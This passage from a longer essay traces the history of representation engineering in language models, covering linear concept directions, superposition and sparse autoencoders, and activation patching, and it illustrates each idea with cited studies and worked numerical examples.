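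Park and colleagues found unrelated concepts to be nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes this finding, reporting the same pattern practically everywhere, even where it should not appear. The theorems also cover only the last layer, which is a bigger limitation for RepE. Lee and colleagues report that reading and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and no one has yet explained why.

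### From word vectors to features

In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and others reported the king and queen pattern in the word vectors of a small recurrent language model. The result was less general than its fame suggests. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy tests of this kind but below 30% on a larger and more varied test published in 2016.

Also in 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and others used the idea to study and reduce gender bias. They took the difference between the two words' vectors in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", applied principal component analysis to the differences, and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation. They then removed that direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as the names of occupations. RepE's reading vectors and projection step work in much the same way, but use a language model's internal activations instead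 of word vectors. Zou and colleagues cite the paper, but only for its finding about bias.

Been Kim and others extended the approach to the hidden layers of image networks in 2018. To find a direction for "striped", they collected activations for striped images and for random ones, then trained a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They also calculated whether a small step in this direction would make the network more confident that an image shows a zebra. This calculation tests whether the network is sensitive to the concept, and it resembles steering.

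The idea was well established before circuit researchers took it up in 2020. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their claims "aren't totally novel", including the claim that features correspond to directions. But they made the idea much more general. Bolukbasi and Kim had looked for directions for concepts they chose in advance, while Olah and colleagues proposed that directions are the basic units of networks, whether or not anyone has a name for them.

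Olah and colleagues also connected directions to weights. A neuron's weights define a direction in the previous layer. If features are directions, a researcher can check a proposed feature by looking at which earlier features it is computed from and which later ones use it. A classifier trained on labelled examples doesn't provide this check. Olah and colleagues applied it to curve detectors and found that later circle detectors used them in the expected way.

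*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, stated the hypothesis for neural networks in general and made it the starting point for a theory of how networks store many features at once. Researchers had already been using the idea for years, but Lee and colleagues credit the paper with popularising the name. They found only five papers that used the phrase by the end of 2022, three of them on unrelated subjects such as animal cognition, and 612 by December 2025.

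### The Othello exchange

The circuits tradition also supplied one of the best-known pieces of evidence. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and others trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. They then trained probes to predict what was on each square from the model's activations, and non-linear probes did far better than linear ones. When they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. This suggested that it used a non-linear representation of the board.

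*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and two co-authors, found that the model's representation of the board was linear after all. The model records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes for black and white were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Because the model predicts moves for both players, "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse its reading every turn. Using the "mine" and "yours" directions, Nanda and his co-authors could alter the model's board by vector addition.

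Anyone who had accepted the first result would have counted Othello-GPT as evidence against linearity. It is less clear that the hypothesis led Nanda to the second result. The paper's acknowledgements thank Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, for pointing out what the findings implied for the hypothesis, so Nanda may have made some of the connection afterwards. The episode also makes other negative results harder to interpret, because a linear probe may have failed only because the researcher chose the wrong concept.

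A linear probe can also find information that the model does not use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the experiment with smaller models. Even a one-layer model represented the board linearly, but interventions showed that it did not use this information to choose its moves, whereas a four-layer model did. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the board layout. This strengthens the case that such models keep track of a board, but provides little evidence about whether they all do so linearly.

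### What steering needs

To steer a model towards a concept $W$, a user needs a direction $d$ such that

$$P(W\mid \ell+\alpha d) > P(W\mid \ell)$$

for most of the relevant inputs and a useful range of strengths. Here $\ell$ is the model's current activation vector and $\alpha$ is a positive number. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes the same inequality in its definition of a linearly represented attribute.

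The condition is almost trivial for a single input, because the output changes more or less smoothly with the activations, so some small step will nearly always raise the probability of the concept. Finding one direction that works for many inputs is harder. Let $g(\ell)$ be the gradient of this probability at $\ell$, which points in the direction of its fastest increase. A small step along $d$ changes the probability by about $\alpha\,d^{\top}g(\ell)$, so $d$ works for every input whose gradient has a positive dot product with it.

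These gradients can point in very different directions. Suppose the gradients for three inputs are (1, 2, 0), (1, −2, 0) and (1, 0, 3). The first two are about 127 degrees apart, yet the direction (1, 0, 0) has a dot product of 1 with all three. A user could steer all three inputs with it, even though the direction that changes the concept most effectively is different for each input.

This condition is much weaker than the strong hypothesis. It concerns a single concept, and it doesn't require that the same direction can measure the concept or that the model uses that direction when nobody is steering it. It also allows side effects, which the intervention sense of Park and colleagues rules out. Users want to avoid side effects, but how much they will tolerate is a practical matter.

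A user can find such a direction by trial and error. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* and report that they found most of their example prompt pairs in minutes. They tried different pairs, searched over layers and strengths, and listed some vectors that failed. This doesn't require a theory of features, but a direction found this way has to be tested on new prompts because it may work only on the ones used to choose it.

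A theory can still give people a reason to try a method. Turner and colleagues point out that adding values to loosely chosen memory locations would wreck most computer programs, and ask why anyone should expect it to work in a transformer. They answer with the linear representation hypothesis, which they take from *Toy Models of Superposition*. But they also cite earlier arithmetic on word vectors and on the internal codes of image generators, which gave them a reason to try the method even without circuit research.

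### Steering as evidence for the hypothesis

Turner and colleagues add to the hypothesis that the direction for a contrast such as love and hate stays roughly the same across many inputs, and they present successful steering as "stronger, experimental evidence" for this. A probe can show that the activations contain information about love, while getting more affectionate text by adding the love vector shows that the later layers respond to it. The difference matters because a model may not use information that a probe can read, as with the board in the one-layer Othello model.

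The argument works for the intervention sense, at least for the prompts that Turner and colleagues examined, a limit they acknowledge. It gives little support to the strong form and doesn't prove that love has one exact direction, since a single vector can work for many inputs whose gradients differ.

The linear representation hypothesis was not yet well established when people began to steer models in 2023, although Bartoszcze and colleagues describe RepE as built upon it. Much of the evidence that language models respond to directions came from steering itself, and Lee and colleagues list activation addition among the studies that support the hypothesis. Some of the evidence that circuit researchers have for linear features therefore came from people who were trying to control models.

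### Where linearity fails

Research on periodic concepts provides the clearest evidence against the strong form. Joshua Engels and others found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and do the same with the months of the year. On a circle, no single direction corresponds to "one day later". If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78), so the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same step to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is outside the circle and back towards Wednesday.

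Steering can still work here if the goal is simpler. Adding a large multiple of Tuesday's vector moves every other day towards Tuesday, so the user can make the model talk about Tuesday, even though no single fixed vector can move each day forward by one.

Supporters of the hypothesis can accommodate circles by letting a feature occupy a plane instead of a line. This keeps the sum in the strong form of the hypothesis but gives up the claim that each feature is a single direction. Other cases depart further from the original hypothesis. Several language models arrange numbers in a spiral when they add two-digit numbers, and a type of recurrent network encodes a token's position in concentric layers, so that distance from the centre carries information that direction does not.

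Whether a model represents a relation linearly also seems to depend on how often the related items appear together in its training data. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study of the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for common pairings, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. If this holds more widely, steering may be least reliable for concepts that a model has rarely seen.

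Some researchers now argue that steering should follow curves. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to learn the surface on which a model's activations lie, then compared the shortest path between two points along that surface with the straight line between them. For many of the 500 random pairs per concept, the path along the surface was much longer, and the distortion differed between concepts such as power-seeking and willingness to be corrected. They conclude that the activation space is not linear.

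That conclusion is too strong, because linear features can produce the same result. Suppose a model has two features that never occur together and have perpendicular directions. All its activations lie on two lines that meet at zero. A path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) that stays on these lines must pass through zero and has length 2, while the straight line between the points has length 1.41. The space therefore looks distorted even though both features are linear.

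The steering results in *Curveball Steering* are more persuasive. The method maps activations into a space where curved patterns become straighter, steers them in that space, and maps them back. In tests on two small models, one Llama and one Phi, it consistently beat linear steering. In artificial data, its advantage grew as Raval and colleagues increased the curvature. Linear steering still worked in many of these cases, but less well.

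*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, examines when linear steering fails. It studies contrastive activation addition, which averages activation differences over many prompt pairs. Steering tended to be unreliable when the individual differences pointed in conflicting directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour overlapped along the steering vector. A user can check both before steering. Rewording the training prompts also produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each vector recovers a behaviour's one true direction, but it fits the weaker condition, which many directions can meet.

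### How far RepE depends on the hypothesis

RepE presupposes a limited kind of linearity. Its control methods need a direction that shifts the output over a range of inputs, and its reading methods need a dot product that tracks the concept. If both conditions failed for honesty, there would be no useful honesty vector. RepE doesn't presuppose the strong form of the hypothesis, which has known counterexamples.

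Historically, RepE owes the linear representation hypothesis mainly to academic research. Mikolov, Bolukbasi and Kim all worked with concept directions before *Zoom In* appeared, and Bolukbasi's procedure is very close to RepE's. To a lesser extent, the circuits tradition probably also influenced RepE through activation addition, whose developers cite *Toy Models of Superposition* for the hypothesis.

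RepE doesn't need tools from circuit research to find a direction. Principal component analysis and linear classifiers are enough, and both predate that research. Sparse autoencoders come from the circuits tradition and assume linear features, but the methods in the 2023 RepE paper don't use them.

The two groups also had closer personal contact than their citations suggest. Wattenberg co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* and both main Othello papers, and Olah and Nanda commented on a draft of the activation addition paper.

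Circuit research has so far done little to explain why linear directions exist. Tom Henighan and Olah suggested in 2023 that networks tend to store information where later layers can easily retrieve it, but Lee and colleagues call this largely speculative. Statistical theory offers a more developed account. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model of language, learning to predict the next word produces linear representations of concepts regardless of the network's architecture. The proof, like the theorems of Park and colleagues, applies only to the last layer, so neither field has yet explained linear directions in the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

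## Superposition

If a network stores each concept as a direction, a layer with 1,000 dimensions can keep at most 1,000 concepts fully separate, because only that many directions can all be perpendicular to one another. A language model presumably has to track far more properties of text than that. Superposition allows a layer to represent more concepts by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which causes some errors.

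Circuit researchers proposed superposition in 2020 to explain neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as the dog neurons in InceptionV1 that also carry its car feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in networks small enough to check by hand.

### The toy model

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then rebuild it:

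$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Each column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is one feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying $h$ by $W^{\top}$ takes its dot product with every direction, giving one reading per feature. The bias $b$ shifts each reading by a fixed amount, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared errors, with more weight on features the researchers have marked as important.

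The entry of $W^{\top}W$ for features $i$ and $j$ is $W_i \cdot W_j$, the overlap between their directions. If the overlap is not zero, activating one feature also changes the value read out for the other. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes an experiment in which a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network learned the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions, and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

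The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while the other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If only the first feature is present, at full strength, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 reduces the neighbours to zero and ReLU removes the negative readings, which leaves 0.69 for the correct feature and zero for the others. The trained network also lengthens its vectors slightly to make up for the 0.31 that the correct feature loses.

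If the first and third features are both present, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, but the absent second feature has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, only the absent feature's reading is above zero. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are present together on about 8% of inputs, so the network can tolerate such mistakes. At 80% sparsity, this rises to about 26%.

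Elhage and colleagues also trained the same network without ReLU. It only ever learned the $m$ most important features, much as PCA would, because every overlap increased its error. With ReLU, a negative overlap does no harm as long as only one feature is active. They then varied the set-up in other ways:

| What they varied | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance and sparsity | Two features, one dimension | The network ignored the extra feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two in opposite directions. It switched abruptly between these solutions. |
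| Sparsity alone | 400 equally important features, 30 dimensions | Directions formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. |
| Correlation | Features that always or never occur together | Features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise lay side by side. Features that never did tended to point in opposite directions. |
| Task | Computing the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons | Each neuron served one feature when features were common, and several when they were rare. |

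Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. Redwood's team found that the boundaries between the solutions looked quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

Some indirect evidence suggests that superposition carries over from toy models to real language models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) worked out that if a toy model represents all its features with overlapping directions, its error should fall in inverse proportion to its number of dimensions. They found this pattern in four families of open language models, although other mechanisms might also produce it.

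### What interference predicts about steering

Two random directions in $m$ dimensions typically overlap by about $\sqrt{1/m}$, which is 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. Liu and colleagues point out that choosing the directions carefully cannot reduce the overlap much, because when there are many more directions than dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by about this amount.

Steering magnifies the effects of these small overlaps. Pushing 100 units along one direction changes the reading of a typical unrelated feature by about 3, up or down. Among 10,000 features with random directions, about 16 overlap with the steering direction by more than 0.1, so their readings change by more than 10.

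Later layers can filter out small errors, as the bias and ReLU do in the toy model. Suppose they filter out any reading below 5 and all 10,000 features start at zero. A push of 50 units would raise about 8 features above that threshold, while a push of 100 would raise about 570. On this account, weak steering should have few side effects, and their number should climb steeply as the push gets stronger.

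If chance overlaps were the main cause of side effects, the side effects should also be unrelated to meaning. Steering feature $i$ should affect feature $j$ as much as steering $j$ affects $i$, since $W_i \cdot W_j$ equals $W_j \cdot W_i$, and steering in a random direction should cause about as many side effects as steering in a deliberately chosen one. But overlaps need not be due to chance. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share a space because they are related. In its example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails lie along a separate axis.

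### Tests of the prediction

In at least one setting, side effects grow with the overlap between directions. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used pairs of opposites to find directions for 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, in the word vectors of Google's Gemma 3 models. They moved each of 301 words along one scale and asked the model to judge it on the others. Moving "winter" toward beautiful, for example, also made the model more likely to associate it with kindness. The side effects were proportional to the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions, which measures their overlap regardless of their length. In the smallest model, the side effects reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales.

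Many of the overlaps, however, were between 0.1 and 0.3, far larger than chance would produce, and they closely matched the associations people reported in a US survey. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a transformation that reduces such overlaps, the words' scores agreed less well with human ratings. A user who removes the side effect on kindness may therefore also remove part of what the model represents as beauty.

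Unrelated features can also interfere with each other. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found that steering one sparse-autoencoder feature in two small models shifted other features more when they overlapped more with it, even after controlling for similarity of meaning.

Overlap plays a much smaller role in the broadest test. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models along directions for about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness, and had another model score the responses for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation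 in these side effects.

This last result is hard to explain if chance overlaps are the main cause, because a random direction overlaps slightly with almost everything. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers also accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects, so many of them may have come from making the model say more or less.

Many of the effects were also asymmetric. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect each way, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. No measure of similarity can predict this, because A is as similar to B as B is to A.

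Interference between two features can still be unequal if a network writes a feature along one direction and reads it along another. The basic toy model cannot do this because it uses $W$ for both, but Elhage and colleagues found a case in their absolute-value network. Ignoring signs, one neuron takes in feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of ½, and the next layer reads A with a weight of ½ and B with a weight of 2. Each feature comes out at the correct strength, since 2 × ½ = 1. But A also adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the reading for B, while B adds ½ × ½ = ¼ to the reading for A. A second neuron suppresses the larger error.

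Predicting side effects therefore requires some knowledge of how later layers read the activations. Ong and colleagues used unsteered text to learn how a change to the activations travels through several layers, and correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become stronger or weaker in 68% to 78% of the cases they flagged. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested 300 autoencoder features in each of four models. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was crowding (how many other features point in similar directions). This fits the theory well, but other statistics did better in other models.

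*SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, recorded 990 unintended changes, of which 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes also tended to be larger. Chance overlaps could produce this imbalance, since a random disturbance to a carefully trained model is more likely to hurt than to help. Structural overlaps could also produce it. A better test of the theory would change the overlaps themselves. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) does this by studying how reducing interference between features helps to isolate the effects of an intervention.

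### Older sources of the idea

Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea", and most of its parts are decades old. In his 1984 report *Distributed Representations*, Geoffrey Hinton described networks in which each unit helps represent many things and each thing involves many units. He also noted that broadly tuned, overlapping units work well only if few of the things they represent are present at once, which is essentially the sparsity condition of the toy model. In a 1986 version of the report, Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart treated overlap as an advantage, because what a network learns about one thing then carries over to similar things. Kozlowski and colleagues cite this argument in support of their findings.

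Sparse coding came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild patches of natural images from a few active elements at a time, and it learned elements resembling the edge detectors in the visual cortex. Compressed sensing, a theory mathematicians developed in the mid-2000s, shows that a list of $n$ numbers with at most $k$ nonzero entries can be reconstructed from roughly $k\log(n/k)$ well-chosen measurements. For 10,000 numbers with 10 nonzero entries, the formula gives about 70, and in practice a small multiple of that is enough.

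In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and others applied these ideas to language, showing that the vector for a word with several meanings is close to a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. They used sparse coding on 300-dimensional word vectors to find about 2,000 directions, and described each word with at most five. The directions for "tie" included one for clothing and one for sports fixtures. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and two others used the same technique on a transformer's activations, which they described as a "linear superposition" of factors. Academic researchers were thus looking for more features than dimensions inside language models before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared.

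The circuits tradition's contribution was narrower. In the toy model the true features are known, so Elhage and colleagues could show that ordinary training produces superposition, which earlier researchers had assumed or inferred. They also worked out when it appears and showed that a network can compute with features while they overlap. The first version of the paper discussed compressed sensing and neuroscience but had no section on the sparse-coding literature. They later added one and thanked two researchers for pointing out related work the paper had missed.

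### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

Superposition is a serious obstacle for circuit researchers, because a weight between two neurons means little if each neuron carries several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues also hoped to show that a model would never deliberately deceive anyone, which would require a complete list of its features. They proposed training models without superposition, finding the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combining the two. They recognised that the second approach was a sparse-coding problem, though an enormous one for a large model.

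A sparse autoencoder is a way of solving it. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $f$ has many more entries than $h$. Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$, where the first term is the error in reconstructing $h$ and the second penalises the total activity in $f$, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty keeps most entries of $f$ at zero, and each column of $W_d$ becomes a candidate feature direction. The toy model compresses many features into a few dimensions and then expands them again, whereas this model expands $h$ into $f$ first and then compresses it.

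Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried this soon after the toy-model paper appeared, and said the paper had inspired them. On artificial data with known features, their autoencoder recovered directions almost identical to the true ones. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. In 2023, a group led by Hoagy Cunningham, which included Sharkey, and another group at Anthropic had more success with language models. The Anthropic group broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

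The historical link from superposition to sparse autoencoders is well documented, although the technique itself came from sparse coding. Superposition remains an obstacle even with these autoencoders. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study how it also affects the weights between features. They call this a central issue for anyone who wants to move from explaining a model's response to one input to describing its circuits in general.

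### Does representation engineering depend on superposition?

Researchers can compute a steering vector without listing a model's features or assuming how many there are, so RepE can avoid the problem that led circuit researchers to use sparse autoencoders.

Zou and colleagues cite *Toy Models of Superposition* for the point that representations are distributed, but this does not require superposition either. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, so neither neuron is easy to interpret alone. Yet the directions are perpendicular, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the features do not interfere. RepE needs the point that features are spread across neurons, which was already available from Hinton's 1984 report.

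In the two-neuron example, rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron. No rotation can do this when there are more features than neurons, so superposition is a stronger reason than that example to stop treating neurons as the basic units. Elhage and colleagues had made this argument in detail a year before Zou and colleagues presented the move away from neurons as a contrast with circuit research. Both groups started from the view that neurons are not the basic units, even if Zou and colleagues reached it by another route.

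The toy model may also help explain why RepE's methods work. PCA is a questionable way to find features in superposition, since it returns no more directions than there are dimensions and makes them all perpendicular. But when Elhage and colleagues trained a network on two sets of ten features, in which the features in each set always occurred together, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular. They suggested that PCA might therefore be reliable on a narrow range of inputs, if real networks behave the same way. RepE applies PCA to such a range, a few dozen prompts built from one template.

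Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a text might resemble known examples of deception only because unrelated features overlap with the ones being measured. This risk applies to RepE's lie detectors, which score a text by its dot product with an honesty direction. Users can check for false resemblances, whether or not superposition causes them, by testing the detector on honest texts about many subjects.

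## Activation patching and other causal tests

A direction can track honesty closely in a model's activations and still have no influence on what the model writes. To find out whether an activation matters, a researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes. Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one run of a model into another. Circuit researchers rely heavily on patching, and the formula for steering reduces to patching under one choice of settings, so RepE may plausibly have borrowed the idea from them.

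### Patching a single fact

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To find where a model recalls the city, an experimenter runs it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt and predicts "Rome". The experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the altered run, the model reads the Louvre prompt and predicts "Paris".
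3. In the patched run, the model reads the Louvre prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation, at one layer and one token, with the value saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

Researchers usually measure the result in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose the logit for "Rome" is 4 higher than the logit for "Paris" in the clean run and 4 lower in the altered run. If it is 2 higher in the patched run, the swap has restored (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75% of the difference. Repeating the swap at every layer and token shows where the model carries the information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

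The map covers only what differs between the prompts. Both are English sentences about a location, so swapping activations between them won't reveal the parts of the model that handle English. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would reveal those parts.

The direction of the swap matters too. Copying clean activations into the altered run tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the correct answer, and copying altered activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. Suppose the model answers correctly only if components A and B are both right. Restoring A alone doesn't fix the answer, because B is still wrong, but damaging A alone makes the answer wrong. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A fixes the answer and damaging A doesn't change it.

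Language models do contain such spare components. When researchers disable certain attention heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads take over some of their work. McGrath and others found in 2023 that such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a test that only disables components can make an important component look minor.

### Ablation, causal tracing and path patching

Several related tests also change activations, and researchers use their names loosely. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* uses "activation patching" for all of them.

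| Test | What the experimenter does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Replaces an activation with its value from a run on another prompt | Whether the activation carries the difference between the prompts |
| Ablation | Replaces an activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs | Whether the model needs the activation for the task |
| Causal tracing | Adds random noise to the numerical codes for the subject's tokens, then restores one activation | Whether that activation can bring back the answer |
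| Path patching | Replaces an activation but lets the change reach only one later component | Whether one component affects another directly |

Ablation is the bluntest of these tests. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives the example of an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. Setting it to zero may ruin the model's performance on every task, which reveals little about any particular one.

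Causal tracing doesn't require a matching second prompt, but the result depends on the amount of noise added. With slightly too little, the model gives the right answer even before any clean activations are restored.

Path patching distinguishes two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, component A influences the output only through component B. In the second, A influences the output directly, while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the effect.

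Even careful patching misses some joint effects. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses idealised cases in which researchers patch one site at a time. When the sites are connected by a matrix multiplication plus a constant, these patches cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of a family of cubic interactions between two sites. The undetectable share rises to 71.4% with five sites.

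### The academic origins of patching

The reasoning behind patching comes from the study of cause and effect in fields like medicine. In 2001 the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin, which also affects their illness. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin.

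In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated individual neurons and attention heads as mediators between the prompt and the output. After the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she". When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To measure how much of the change passed through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it would have had with "man". This operation is activation patching, and they called the resulting change the natural indirect effect.

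A researcher can run the same network with and without a change as often as necessary, while a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Vig and colleagues tested many components this way, both separately and together. In one set of sentences, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all of them.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used the same operation, which they called an interchange intervention, to test whether the language model BERT follows a particular algorithm. Dancing implies moving, but "not" reverses the implication, so not moving implies not dancing. The hypothesis was that BERT first computes the relation between the two words, then reverses it if the sentence contains "not". If so, swapping the vector that stores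 the relation should change the answer in predictable cases. They made about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of examples in their dataset of 2,678. BERT behaved as predicted on four subsets of the data, and the largest subset contained 98 examples.

A year later, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed this into a general method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They explain it with a network that adds three numbers. A researcher might suspect that one location stores the sum of the first two. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. If the researcher copies in that location's activation from a run on 4, 5 and 6, the output should change to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A probe might find the sum at a location the network never uses, but copying in an activation there would leave the output at 6.

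Academic researchers had also changed activations both to analyse a model and to control its behaviour. In 2018, five years before the RepE paper, Mario Giulianelli and others used probes to adjust a recurrent network's activations as it read a sentence, so that it kept track of whether the subject was singular or plural. The network then became better at making verbs agree with their subjects.

### From ROME to circuit research

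Many people learned about patching from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), usually called the ROME paper after its editing method, Rank-One Model Editing. The paper introduced causal tracing and applied it to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject of a fact, such as "The Space Needle", lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Further tests suggested that most of this effect came from MLP layers.

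Meng and colleagues then tried to change a fact there. They replaced the output of one MLP layer with a trial vector and adjusted the vector until the model's output put the Space Needle in Paris. Next they edited the layer's weights so that it would produce this vector without the replacement. The same paper thus used interventions on activations both to locate a fact and to control the model's output about it.

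*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that many facts did not show the pattern of causal traces that Meng and colleagues had described. It also found that their edits carried over poorly to synonyms and to reversed versions of a fact, which suggests that the method had changed word associations more than knowledge.

Meng and colleagues credit Vig's paper and Pearl's mediation analysis for ROME's causal test, and they use the same terms for the effects they measure. Yonatan Belinkov, who later complained that RepE neglected earlier work, co-wrote both the ROME paper and Vig's.

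Circuit researchers took up patching soon afterwards. Earlier circuit work had concentrated on reading algorithms from a network's weights, but Kevin Wang and others relied mainly on interventions in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "John and Mary went shopping, and John gave some milk to" with "Mary", and introduced path patching to trace how the attention heads involved affect one another. In his guide, Nanda still regards reverse-engineering the weights as the gold standard of evidence, but expects interventions to work better on real models, which are messy.

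Circuit researchers borrowed patching and improved it. Redwood Research later developed causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by replacing everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. Nanda's guide and his software library TransformerLens made patching easier for newcomers.

Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this guide classifies methods oddly. Nanda puts patching, which he credits to the ROME paper, under "Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques", but puts ROME's editing method under "Non-MI Techniques", along with principal component analysis, probing and concept activation vectors. The division has some logic, since patching helps researchers understand a model while ROME changes it. But anyone using the guide to compile track records would split credit for the ROME paper between circuit research and another field, although the same four people did both parts. They would also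 place the main tools of RepE's reading methods outside circuit research.

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Vig's and Geiger's 2020 papers with first applying patching to neural networks. Heimersheim and Nanda cite both, along with earlier work by Soulos and others. Circuit research still gets credit for the technique, however. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) attributes patching to the mechanistic interpretability literature, but *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as an application of causal mediation analysis.

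### When steering becomes patching

Activation addition steers a model with the difference between its activations on two contrasting inputs, $x^+$ and $x^-$. If $h(x)$ is the activation for the current input at a given layer and token, and $a$ sets the strength, the new activation is

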